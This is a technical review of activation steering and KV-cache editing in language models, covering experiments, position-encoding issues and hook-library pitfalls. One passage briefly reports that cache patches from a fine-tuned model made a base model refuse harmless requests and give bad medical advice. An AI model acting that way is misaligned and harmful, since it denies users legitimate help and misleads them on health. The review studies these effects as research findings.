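The study shows that output can deteriorate while the measured size of the steering stays the same, and that this depends on the behaviour. Edits could still accumulate in the cache even though the position stays constant, because a measurement at a single edited layer would miss the effects of earlier edits on the layers above it.

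One approach is to weaken the edit as the answer grows. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) starts with a strong edit, lets it decay, and reports less repetition than with constant steering. The repetition could come from old edits accumulating, or from a constant push towards the same words being harmful at every step. Weakening the edit would help in either case, so the improvement doesn't show which one caused the repetition.

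### Does the effect of a single edit survive?

Edits can build up only if each one has a lasting effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested for such an effect within one forward pass. They added a vector to the last prompt token's activation at one layer and subtracted it at a later one.

Suppose the stream holds $h$ before the edit, and the layers between the two hooks add updates that sum to $u(h)$ in a normal run. With the vector $v$ added, they compute $u(h+v)$ instead. After the subtraction, the stream differs from a normal run by

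$$\bigl[h+v+u(h+v)-v\bigr]-\bigl[h+u(h)\bigr]=u(h+v)-u(h).$$

The vector itself is gone, leaving only the intermediate layers' response to it. If those layers have already turned the edit into a lasting representation of the task, the model should still give the steered answer.

The prompts contained worked examples of a word task, such as translating English into Spanish, but the answers were shuffled so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Steering was meant to restore the right behaviour. For each of two models, Shih and colleagues built eight vectors covering four tasks and kept the seven that had a clear effect.

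Subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect in all fourteen cases. Much of the effect survived only if the subtraction came at block 22 to 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, or block 18 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. By then, comparison vectors could also affect the answer, so the surviving effect is not clear evidence of a separate task representation. For most of the forward pass, the steering seems to depend on the vector still being in the residual stream.

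In the two settings where Shih and colleagues made the comparison, these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for correct and shuffled examples, so smaller edits might behave differently. More importantly, the experiment follows the edit through layers, not through generated tokens. After the subtraction, the altered keys and values from the layers between the two hooks remain in the cache, and the test does not measure how they affect later tokens over a long answer.

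An edit can also disappear without anyone subtracting it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept from the activations, detected the change at the edited layer but not a few layers later. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the change lasted to the output. They suggest that the cause is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance. Alternatively, the later layers may have added so much to the stream that the edit no longer stood out.

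Shih and colleagues also found a case in which a single edit lasts. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one written token without changing the token itself. The model then usually applied the next move to the edited state instead of the state in the text. This happened in 80% of cases for one set of rules ($Q_8$) and 91% for another ($D_8$), compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

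When the model generated the rest by itself under the $D_8$ rules, each of the next three states followed from the edited state in about 86% of cases. The effect was weaker under $Q_8$ but still above chance. By then the model had written states that followed from the edit, so the text could preserve the edit's effect.

The first step, however, depended on the cache. Under $Q_8$, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the effect. Assuming equal attention across tokens gives a poor estimate here because the prediction at that position depends on exactly the information stored at the edited token. How quickly an edit fades thus depends on how much text has been added and on whether later predictions require information from the edited token.

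The few measurements of how long an edit's effects last give different results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds weak vectors at the last prompt token of a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. Their effects on the next-token scores lasted about 32 tokens. But Zhu and Zhu's formatting edits still affected the last line of an answer after a long passage of reasoning.

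### Restarting an answer during steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe a correction that appears in the generated text, unlike self-repair, which happens inside a forward pass and leaves no visible sign. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions at every generated token. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The steering stayed active throughout, and the second attempt still contained an odd reference to a law of optics.

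The study used 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and sparse autoencoder steering vectors for topics unrelated to the questions. For each vector, the researchers looked for a strength at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model divided the answers into attempts and scored each one. It marked a new attempt only where the text explicitly announced a new start.

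Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of the steered answers, the last attempt was also better than the first, which is how McKenzie and colleagues define successful resistance. This rate was below 1% in each of four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on the autoencoder.

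The difference between the models may be due to size, but they also differ in architecture and training. The researchers chose the steering layer for Llama-3.3-70B partly because the behaviour was easier to interpret there. The software also penalised repeated tokens to prevent loops, and this penalty could have hidden some accumulated damage or made it easier for the model to leave the unwanted topic.

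To test whether the model responds to the disturbance inside it or to the strange text it has written, McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers. This model had no hook and no edited cache, so only the effect of the text remained.

| Run | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steered throughout | 2–3% | About 50% |
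| Unsteered, continuing the steered text | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |

The rate for steered answers is lower than the earlier 7.4% because this test left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early. The comparison also somewhat favours the unsteered runs, because the researchers took the text from answers in which the steered model later restarted. Still, the unsteered runs show that off-topic text is enough to cause a restart. Continued steering appears to make a restart less likely and less successful.

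The reason the model can stay on topic afterwards is less clear. In 447 successful cases, the text after the restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length and let it continue, the continuation scored 30.4. Without such a passage, its output scored 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement, and that either the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may explain the rest.

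That estimate probably attributes too much to an internal mechanism, because the 447 cases were all successes by definition, while the continuations in the other two conditions included failures. A fairer test would be to generate several continuations with the steered model from the point of each restart and count them all.

McKenzie and colleagues looked for a mechanism and found 26 autoencoder features that respond differently to answers that match their question and answers that don't. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. About half of the 26 were not more active when the text was off-topic, so they are hard to interpret as a detector of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing the features lowered successful restarts from about 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238,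 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the question if it went off topic, the share of steered answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The same vector at the same strength can therefore seem less effective over a whole answer when the prompt encourages the model to check what it has written.

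## What changes if the cached keys and values are edited directly?

The edits described so far change the residual stream and reach the KV cache only through the layers above the hook. A program can instead change some of the stored keys and values after prefill, then let the model generate normally. This needs no hook and affects generation only through the cache and the generated text.

### How cache steering works

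Belitsky and colleagues use this kind of edit to make small models reason before they answer. They build pairs of prompts from training questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same examples followed by the same new question, but the examples in the positive prompt include step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o, while those in the negative prompt give only the final answers.

The researchers run both prompts and record the key $k_l$ and value $v_l$ of the final token in every layer $l$. The steering vectors are the average differences over $N$ pairs:

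$$S^k_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(k^{+}_{l,n}-k^{-}_{l,n}\right),\qquad S^v_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(v^{+}_{l,n}-v^{-}_{l,n}\right).$$

For a new question, prefill runs without any edit. The program then changes the stored entries of one token in all layers, using one strength for keys and another for values:

$$k_l^{*}=k_l+c^k S^k_l,\qquad v_l^{*}=v_l+c^v S^v_l.$$

For most datasets, the edit worked best at the last token of the prompt, which has the same role as the token that supplied the vectors. But prefill has already produced the prediction for the first generated token, so an edit made there comes too late to affect it. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a newline. The model predicts the first token of its answer from this extra position, where it can attend to the edited entry.

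### Comparison with per-step steering

The main experiments test six models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: science questions (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and everyday physics (PIQA). Belitsky and colleagues use Contrastive Activation Addition for per-step steering, applying it at one middle layer and every generated token. The table gives accuracy under greedy decoding, averaged over the six models. The instruction is "Let's think step by step".

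| Benchmark | No edit | Instruction | Per-step steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| GSM8K | 49.1% | 50.9% | 49.6% | 49.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| PIQA | 65.9% | 68.2% | 66.3% | 67.5% |

Cache steering beat per-step steering in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.1 percentage points on average. The written instruction did as well as cache steering, averaging 59.1% against 59.0%. When the models sampled their answers, cache steering beat the unedited model in 14 of 24 combinations, but it was not compared with per-step steering.

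The edit changed the models' behaviour more than their accuracy. The average answer grew from 120 tokens to 287 with the edit and to 182 with the instruction. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, the edit raised accuracy on a subset of MATH from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the instruction lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, both raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%.

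These results don't show that editing once is better than editing repeatedly. Cache steering changed every layer, while per-step steering changed only one. Belitsky and colleagues also tuned the number of prompt pairs, the number of worked examples and both strengths for cache steering. For per-step steering, they kept the numbers of pairs and examples fixed and tried three strengths and three to seven candidate layers.

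Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 for per-step steering. Adding one vector takes far less computation than a forward pass, so most of the extra 5 milliseconds probably comes from the software that applies the hook.

### Does a single edit avoid amplification?

Belitsky and colleagues argue that per-step edits accumulate across layers and tokens, so small changes can compound into oversteering. Stored keys and values are fixed, so they think editing them in every layer avoids this risk. They present this as an intuition and did not measure how either kind of edit grows inside the model.

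Their evidence is that accuracy changes little with the settings. On ARC-Challenge with Llama-3.2-1B, they raised the value strength from 1 to 10. Accuracy peaked at 55.0% at a strength of 6 and fell below 52% above 8. Varying the key strength between 0 and 0.4 also made little difference, with accuracy peaking at 56.4%. But the unedited model scores 53.7%, and with 1,172 test questions each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Results that vary so little and stay so close to the unedited score may only mean that the edit barely affects accuracy.

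They also report that per-step steering is more sensitive, based on a grid search over a smaller subset of the questions. But the two methods measure strength on different scales, so tripling the strength of a residual edit at every token may not be comparable to tripling the strength of a value edit at one token.

The equal-attention head from the worked example shows that a cache edit can compound too. Suppose a program adds 1 to the cached value of the last prompt token in each of ten layers, and the next token can see five positions. In the first layer, the head's output shifts by 1/5, or 0.2. This shift enters the new token's residual stream and changes its own value in the second layer. The second head therefore shifts by $(1+0.2)/5=0.24$. After ten layers that follow the same rule, the total shift is

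$$\left(1+\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{10}-1\approx 5.2.$$

Ten separate shifts of 0.2 would add up to only 2. The edited entry stays fixed, as Belitsky and colleagues say, but the newer token's state changes from layer to layer. With a 100-token prompt, the total shift is only about 0.10, and almost none of it comes from compounding.

Cache edits have also caused oversteering. Belitsky and colleagues tried to give a 360-million-parameter model several styles of reasoning, including one that states a strategy before carrying it out. About half of the answers in that style repeated the word "Strategy:" in a loop. The researchers attribute this to a steering strength that was probably too high.

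*Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) provides a sharper example, in which cache edits steer models towards writing code that checks for errors. With Qwen3-8B, all outputs were valid code at a strength of 2, but only 20% were valid at 3. With Llama-3.1-8B, all outputs were valid at 3, but only 27% were at 7. These edits change the cached values for a whole stored text, so they are larger than an edit to one token. A one-shot cache edit avoids adding a new vector at every token, but the evidence doesn't show that this makes it generally stable.

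### Combinations that a residual edit can't produce

A residual edit changes a position's keys and values together, in every layer above the edit. A cache edit can change a value without changing its key, or change layer 3's entries without changing the stored entries in layers 4 and above.

Editing the cache directly allows many more changes than a single residual edit does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 entries at each position, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for its keys and 1,024 for its values. Within one layer, a residual edit could therefore produce a wide range of key and value changes. But the 32 layers together store 65,536 numbers per token, and for a given earlier text, the 4,096 numbers entering the first layer determine all of them. Most combinations across layers therefore cannot be produced by any single residual edit.

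Pustovit claims that no text could produce the edited cache. This is probably true, since there are only finitely many texts of a given length, but the same holds for almost any steered activation. It matters more whether the model still handles the edited cache sensibly, and the collapse at higher strengths shows that it doesn't always.

A program can also add entries instead of changing existing ones. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts a written reminder into extra keys and values and attaches them only in selected layers, such as 5 of the 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas an ordinary prompt would store the reminder in all 48. A questionnaire measured personality steering as the change in the intended trait minus the average change in the others. With this model, the method scored 0.270, compared with 0.115 for Contrastive Activation Addition and 0.355 for a written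 prompt.

### Adding to the same entry at every step

Code written for per-step steering can cause a serious error when someone adapts it to the cache. A residual hook receives a new vector at every decoding step, but the cache keeps all earlier additions. If the program adds $cS$ to the same value at each of 20 steps, the stored value becomes

$$v+\underbrace{cS+cS+\dots+cS}_{20\text{ times}}=v+20\,cS.$$

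In the equal-attention example with four prompt tokens, a correct one-shot edit to the last prompt token shifts the head's output by $c/5$ at the first decoding step and $c/24$ at the twentieth. With the error, the shift grows from $c/5$ ($0.20c$) to $20c/24$ ($0.83c$). A researcher could easily mistake this growth for evidence that the model amplifies the edit.

The same mistake does more harm with keys. Suppose one addition raises an attention score by 0.2, which multiplies the token's unnormalised attention weight by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$. With the same query, twenty additions raise the score by 4 and multiply the weight by about 55. Repeated scaling is worse still, because multiplying a value by 1.5 twenty times makes it about 3,300 times as large.

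The error disappears if the program edits the cache only once. If the strength has to change during generation, the program can keep a copy of the original value and compute each new version from it.

### Why keys depend on their position

Rotary position encoding tells many current models, including Llama and Qwen, where each token stands. It divides every query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Writing $R_p$ for the rotation at position $p$ and $\tilde q,\tilde k$ for the vectors before rotation, the attention score between a query at $i$ and a key at $j$ depends on

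$$(R_i\tilde q)\cdot(R_j\tilde k)=\tilde q\cdot R_{j-i}\,\tilde k.$$

The positions therefore affect the score only through the distance between them. The software normally stores keys after rotating them, so a cached key reflects both the token's content and its position. Values are not rotated.

A program that moves a key from position $a$ to position $b$ has to undo the old rotation and apply the new one, $k_b=R_bR_a^{-1}k_a$. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested this correction by moving the cached entries of a long document about a user. The model's decisions matched those from full recomputation in 18% of cases without the correction and 78% with it. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by storing their extra keys before rotation.

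Rotation also affects the result of subtracting one cached key from another. Suppose two tokens at positions 100 and 103 have identical keys before rotation. The fastest-turning pair of dimensions usually rotates by one radian per position, so its two stored versions are 3 radians apart and point in almost opposite directions. Their difference is nearly twice as long as either one, even though the content is the same. A pair that turns by a thousandth of a radian per position hardly differs between the two keys.

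This may matter for cache steering. The positive prompts contain extra reasoning, so their final tokens come later than those of the negative prompts, and the key vector $S^k$ mixes a difference in content with a difference in position. Belitsky and colleagues define their method for both keys and values, but their tuned key strength is zero for nearly every combination of model and benchmark, so their main results come almost entirely from value edits.

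Pustovit edits only the cached values, because the keys are rotated. An early version that changed both keys and values produced coherent output 27% of the time at a strength of 1, while editing only values kept all outputs coherent at that strength. On a test of 15 tasks, value edits raised the score for error-checking in Qwen3-8B's code from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 3.67 for a written prompt. Editing the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them.

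However, rotation may not explain why the key edits failed. The published equation for values combines three caches position by position. If the early version treated keys the same way, all three keys at a position had the same rotation, and adding or subtracting them would give a correctly rotated key. In that case, the damage could have come from the shift in attention that key edits cause.

In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), scaling cached keys consistently worked better than scaling cached values. Multiplying a key by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so the rotation remains correct. The paper's method also includes a safeguard against oversteering, which may make key edits safer than they would be alone.

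### Tokens that still reflect the old entry

Suppose a program processes "The cat sat on" and then replaces the cached keys and values for "cat" with those for "dog". The entries for "sat" and "on" don't change, so in the higher layers they still contain whatever information those positions took from "cat" during prefill. A residual edit made at "cat" during prefill would have changed those higher-layer entries too.

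*KVEraser* (2026) describes the same two routes by which text that a user wants to remove from a cache can affect new tokens. New tokens can attend to the text's own entries, or to later entries that the model computed while the text was still there. Overwriting the text's own entries leaves the later ones unchanged.

In one of Li's examples, a customer-support prompt gives the user's role as a verified administrator and includes a rule that the model must pass requests from suspended users to another team. After prefill, the program changes the role to "suspended user" by replacing the keys and values of two of the prompt's roughly 958 tokens. The model then chooses its next action. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on eight such tasks, without step-by-step reasoning.

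| Change after prefill | Correct decisions | Share of tokens processed again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0% |
| Replace only the changed field | 0.00 | 0.6% |
| Recompute the tokens whose entries differ most | 0.13 | 14.5% |
| Add a written correction near the end | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| Process the whole prompt again | 1.00 | 100% |

When the model reasoned step by step, replacing only the field raised the score from 0.00 to 1.00. The model generates its reasoning tokens after the edit, so it can use the changed field to work out the decision again. This takes extra tokens. In one recorded case, the model used 926 reasoning tokens after the field edit, compared with 249 after a clean prefill with the new role. Eight tasks are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since the 95% interval for zero successes reaches 37%.

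Li's other experiments support the explanation. In one, changing a single word in the rule reverses the correct decision, while the field stays the same. Copying the cached entries of all the tokens after that word from one version to the other transferred essentially the whole decision in three models. Copying only the changed word's entries transferred almost nothing. The field was identical in both versions, so the later tokens must hold more than a copy of it.

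Much of this information is stored at a few tokens, such as punctuation marks and line breaks. Copying the eight most influential positions recovered 74% to 79% of the change in the decision, while copying eight random positions recovered at most 3.5%. In two other models, random positions recovered about half, so the information is sometimes more spread out.

The result also depends on the task. When the model only had to look up an attribute and repeat it almost word for word, editing the field alone recovered 25% to 63% of the change. The model has less to compute in advance at later tokens if the answer is already in the prompt.

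After a direct edit, the cached values at later tokens can differ considerably from those a new prefill would produce. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced a passage in the middle of long prompts and compared the old values after it with recomputed ones. The median cosine similarity between the two (1 means the vectors point in the same direction) was 0.68 to 0.75 just after the passage and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the prompt. Correcting the rotation of the keys did not remove the differences in content.

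Distant tokens can still matter even when their cached entries have changed little. Yang and colleagues first recomputed the entries that had changed most and measured how often the model's continuation exactly matched the one it would give after a full recomputation. Also recomputing a few distant blocks that received a lot of attention raised this rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, while recomputing an equal number of random blocks instead gave no consistent improvement.

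Some cache edits succeed without updating any later token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* scales up the cached values of an instruction in the system prompt and scales down those of a conflicting instruction from the user. In one test, this made Llama-3.1-70B follow the system prompt in 92.0% of its answers, up from 4.9%. The model can probably read an instruction such as "answer in English" directly from the instruction's own tokens while it writes. The method also edits whole instructions, whereas Li replaces two tokens.

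Cache steering mostly avoids the problem by editing the last token of the original prompt, which has almost no text after it. Replacing the cache for the entire prompt also avoids it. In *KV-Cache Patching*, whole-prompt patches from a fine-tuned model often made the base model answer in German or refuse harmless requests, but they mostly failed to transfer skills such as extracting data into a fixed format. For some traits, such as giving bad medical advice, the result changed substantially when the patch left out just the last prompt token.

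Editing a cached entry doesn't update the entries for later tokens, so the number of out-of-date entries grows as the model generates more text. If a researcher edits the entry for generated token 10 after the model has processed token 100, the entries for tokens 11 to 100 still come from the old version. The researcher can update them by keeping the edited entry and running those 90 tokens through the model again under teacher forcing. Comparing the next prediction before and after this update shows how much of the old information the later entries already contained.

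## How is a per-step edit programmed, and which mistakes are common?

Most of the studies above edit the residual stream with a hook and let a software library run the generation loop. The hook takes only a few lines of code, but working out which token each vector belongs to is harder, because the library runs the hook once per forward pass and the number of tokens in a pass varies.

### A generation loop with a hook

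The pseudocode below adds a steering vector at the last prompt token and at every generated token. Positions start at 1, as in the earlier examples, while the index `i` within a single pass starts at 0, as in Python.

```
new   = prompt tokens         # "The cat sat on"
start = 1                     # position of the first token in new
first = length(prompt)        # first position to edit, here 4
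cache = empty

function hook(h):             # h holds one vector per token in new
    for i = 0 to length(new) - 1:
        position = start + i
        if position >= first:
            h[i] = h[i] + alpha * v
    return h

attach hook to layer L
repeat until the answer is complete:
    scores, cache = model(new, cache)     # runs the hook once
    next  = choose(scores at the last token)
    start = start + length(new)
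    new   = [next]
remove hook
```

The hook needs the position because the same index means different tokens on different passes.

| Forward pass | Tokens in `new` | Index 0 | Index 3 | Last index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 4 | The | on | on |
| Decoding step 1 | 1 | the | None | the |
| Decoding step 2 | 1 | mat | None | mat |

A hook that edits index 0 changes "The" during prefill and then every generated token. Index 3 exists only during prefill, so `h[3]` raises an error in a decoding step, which makes the mistake obvious. The slice `h[3:4]` is empty in a decoding step, so the program continues without making an edit. The edit therefore affects only the prompt, and a researcher who sees its effect weaken might conclude that per-step edits fade.

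The position rule also works with full recomputation, where `new` is the whole text on every pass and `start` stays at 1. If the strength changes during the answer, the hook should compute it from the position, not the number of passes.

A library's own `generate` function keeps track of `start` internally, so the hook has to get the position from somewhere else. The best source is usually the position numbers that the library passes to the model with the tokens. In TransformerLens, for example, the generation loop passes only the newest token after prefill, along with its position counted from 0. The length of the KV cache is less reliable because, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the cache stops growing in layers with sliding-window or chunked attention once it reaches its maximum size. A hook that used this length would then give every new token the same position.

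Other shortcuts fail in situations that come up later in this section.

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| More than one token means prefill | One-token prompts, full recomputation, speculative decoding |
| The first call contains the whole prompt | Prompts processed in chunks |
| The cache length gives the position | Sliding-window and chunked attention |
| The last index is the newest token of the text | Right padding, speculative decoding |

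### What the libraries edit by default

TransformerLens is a library for reading and editing activations. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced the current major version on April 17, 2026. Its main class, TransformerBridge, wraps Hugging Face's own model code, whereas the older HookedTransformer class used a separate implementation. The function `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for one forward pass and then removes them (TransformerLens, *The Hook System*), so to edit a whole answer, a researcher has to call `generate` inside a `with model.hooks(...)` block, which keeps the hooks attached until the block ends. The hook then receives all prompt positions during prefill and one position per decoding step. With the KV cache turned off, the hook receives the whole text so far at every step.

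A common mistake is to call `run_with_hooks` on the prompt and then call `generate`. The second call starts with an empty KV cache and no hook, so the edit doesn't affect the generated text. Under greedy decoding, the output is identical to the unedited model's.

With NNsight, the researcher writes ordinary Python code that reads or replaces a layer's output while the model runs. The page for version 0.6.2 on PyPI, the Python package index, shows a loop over `tracer.iter[:]` that runs the code at every generation step. If the model writes five tokens, the loop covers prefill and four decoding steps. Because prefill processes the whole prompt, an edit without a token index changes the layer's output at every prompt token. Code outside such a loop should act only the first time the model reaches the layer, during prefill.

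NNsight's package page recommends a loop with a fixed end, such as `tracer.iter[:5]`, so that code after the loop still runs. But if someone later raises the answer length to 200 tokens and leaves the 5 unchanged, the last 195 passes run without an edit.

The documentation of pyvene, a Stanford library, is harder to interpret. Its `generate` function has an `intervene_on_prompt` option, which is off by default. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.intervenable_base.IntervenableModel* describes the option as "Whether only intervene on prompt" and lists edits during generation as a feature for the next release. But Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, leaves the option off and adds a "happy" vector to a story model's feedforward outputs "when the model decodes". The default probably edits generated tokens and leaves the prompt alone, in which case it can't change the first generated token.

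| Call | Edit during prefill | Edit during decoding |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, `run_with_hooks` | Yes | No |
| TransformerLens, `generate` inside `model.hooks` | Yes | Yes |
| NNsight, code outside a step loop | Probably | Probably not |
| NNsight, code inside `tracer.iter[:]` | Yes | Yes |
| pyvene, `generate` | Probably not | Probably |
| NNsight with vLLM | Needs a test | Needs a test |

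The last row concerns vLLM, a program for running language models quickly for many users. NNsight's release notes describe rewritten vLLM support in version 0.5.13, including support for models split across several GPUs. Version 0.5.14 requires vLLM 0.12 or later for this feature. The defaults for ordinary generation may not carry over, because vLLM schedules forward passes differently.

A guide's wording can also leave it unclear which tokens are edited by default. For example, mlxterp's *Text Generation with Interventions* describes edits at "every generation step", which could mean that the first step edits all prompt tokens or only the last one. These two options can require very different edit strengths, as the matching-strength calculation showed.

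A researcher can check whether the hook edits the intended positions by having it print how many positions it edited on each pass. For example, if the researcher generates 20 tokens from a four-token prompt, editing from the last prompt token onwards should give 20 lines with one edit each. Four edits on the first line mean the hook edited the whole prompt, and zero mean it missed the last prompt token.

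### Edits that miss their token

Failing to edit the last prompt token matters most when the answer is short. POPE is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, so the first generated token is usually the answer, and steering that begins at the first decoding step starts too late to change it. A score exactly equal to the unedited model's is a sign of this mistake.

The same symptom can have other causes. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Dual-Phase Softmax Steering on Llama-2 Residual Stream Yields Identical POPE Results*, a user had edited the last prompt token correctly during prefill, but the answers still didn't change. The code was meant to make the model attend more to the image, but it skipped the edit without a warning whenever the image tokens already received enough attention. It also hard-coded the image's position as directly after the start token, although each prompt opened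 with the label "USER:". A reply warned against fixed positions and suggested comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" in a single prefill pass, with and without the edit. If the scores are the same, the edit probably isn't reaching the model.

Positions can also be off by one. Many models expect a special start token before the text. According to *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, TransformerLens' reference page for TransformerBridge, the library adds this token by default when it converts text to tokens, but `generate` adds it only if the model's own tokenizer does. If that tokenizer doesn't add a start token, a position found with the conversion function is one too high for `generate`. Printing the tokens next to their positions reveals the error.

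Counting from 0 causes similar confusion. Wu's tutorial describes location 3 as the third token, but its code uses 3 as an array index, which selects the fourth. In "The capital of Spain is", the code would edit "Spain" instead of "of".

Some mistakes affect the comparison run and not the edited run. According to TransformerLens's guide, hooks added by hand stay attached until the researcher removes them. If they are left on, the next "unedited" run is steered too, so the edit seems to have no effect. The normal removal command clears hooks marked as permanent only when given an extra option. Using the `with` block avoids the problem for temporary hooks.

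Another mistake is to treat the activations that TransformerLens's `generate` returns with `return_cache=True` as a record of the steered run. These activations are stored for analysis and are separate from the KV cache. `generate` computes them for the whole text in one extra forward pass after generation, and the reference page describes this pass as clean. To record what the model computed while generating, the researcher has to save the activations in the hook.

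After an upgrade from HookedTransformer to TransformerBridge, old steering vectors may not match the new activations. HookedTransformer adjusted a model's weights when loading it, for example by centring the weights that write to the residual stream, while TransformerBridge keeps the original weights. If a strength is given as a multiple of the activation length, the same multiple may also produce an edit of a different size. Larson recommends a compatibility mode for work that depends on the old adjustments.

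### Padding and batches

Researchers usually run several prompts in a batch. The software stores the batch as a rectangular array, so it adds padding tokens to shorter prompts and uses an attention mask to mark which tokens are real. For example, if a batch contains "The cat sat on" and "Dogs bark", with padding on the left, the padding tokens go before "Dogs bark".

| | Index 0 | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 |
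|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | The | cat | sat | on |
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shorter prompt | padding | padding | Dogs | bark |
| Position | – | – | 1 | 2 |

Index 1 is "cat" in one prompt and padding in the other, so an edit there steers only the longer prompt. The last index is correct for both. With padding on the right, the last index of the shorter prompt would be padding, and the edit would miss "bark". The typical symptom is that steering works on a prompt when it is run alone but not in a batch, or that the effect depends on which other prompts are in the batch.

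TransformerLens's `generate` always pads a list of prompts on the left, but the older `HookedTransformer` class pads on the right by default (*transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*). A researcher who uses an old analysis script to find the best token index and reuses it in `generate` may therefore edit the wrong token, even though both programs work as documented.

The remedy is to compute positions from the attention mask by counting the real tokens up to each index. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, three padding tokens followed by five real ones get the positions 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The padding has the same position as the first real token, so the hook also has to check the mask. TransformerLens numbers its padding 1, which creates the same ambiguity with the second real token. In the pseudocode, `first` also needs a separate value for each prompt, here 4 and 2.

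Answers in a batch end at different times. TransformerLens keeps running the whole batch until every answer is complete and adds end tokens to the finished ones. The hook still edits the activations at these tokens, which doesn't change the finished text but distorts the count of edits per answer and any average over activations.

Older NNsight code can fail silently when prompts are batched. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) uses `layer.output[0]` for a layer's activations, because the layer returned several items and the activations came first. On the current package page, a GPT-2 layer returns the activations directly, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. Code that then indexes prompts, tokens and vector entries will stop with an error, but code that adds a vector to all of `output[0]` will steer only the first prompt. Printing the array's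 shape before the edit reveals the mistake.

### Problems in serving software

Programs such as vLLM save time by combining, splitting and reusing forward passes. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that these programs offer limited support for reading or changing activations, and it presents one of several tools that add this support. vLLM's features include continuous batching, chunked prefill and speculative decoding (vLLM, 2024). The mistakes described here are inferred from how such features work, not drawn from reported cases.

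Continuous batching lets new requests join while others are already generating, so one forward pass can contain a whole prompt from one user and a single new token from another. A hook that edits everything in the pass steers both users' answers, and results change with server traffic. The edit therefore has to be attached to a request rather than to the model. vLLM-Lens, a vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference, works this way and can apply different edits to requests in the same batch.

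Chunked prefill splits a long prompt over several passes. With chunks of 256 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes four passes, which end at positions 256, 512, 768 and 1,000. A hook that edits the last index during prefill makes four edits instead of one. A hook that edits the last index only on the first call makes one edit, but at position 256, so it misses the last prompt token. Both bugs appear only when the prompt is longer than one chunk. The position rule from the pseudocode fixes them without chunk-specific code.

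Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks together in one pass. Suppose the small model proposes four tokens. The large model processes five positions: the newest token of the text and the four proposals. If the hook edits only the last index, it edits only the fourth proposal. If the large model then accepts only the first two proposals, the software discards the other two, including the only one that was edited. The researcher will see steering get weaker as the number of proposals goes up. A counter inside the hook would also be wrong, because it has advanced by five although only three of these positions remain in the cache. The hook should edit all five positions according to their absolute index in the sequence, or the researcher can switch speculative decoding off.

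Servers can also run more passes than the final text requires. According to the blog post *vLLM-Lens*, vLLM's scheduler often schedules more tokens than it needs, so the plugin trims the extra activations before returning them. A researcher who records activations with a custom hook has to trim them too, or the recordings will be longer than the answer.

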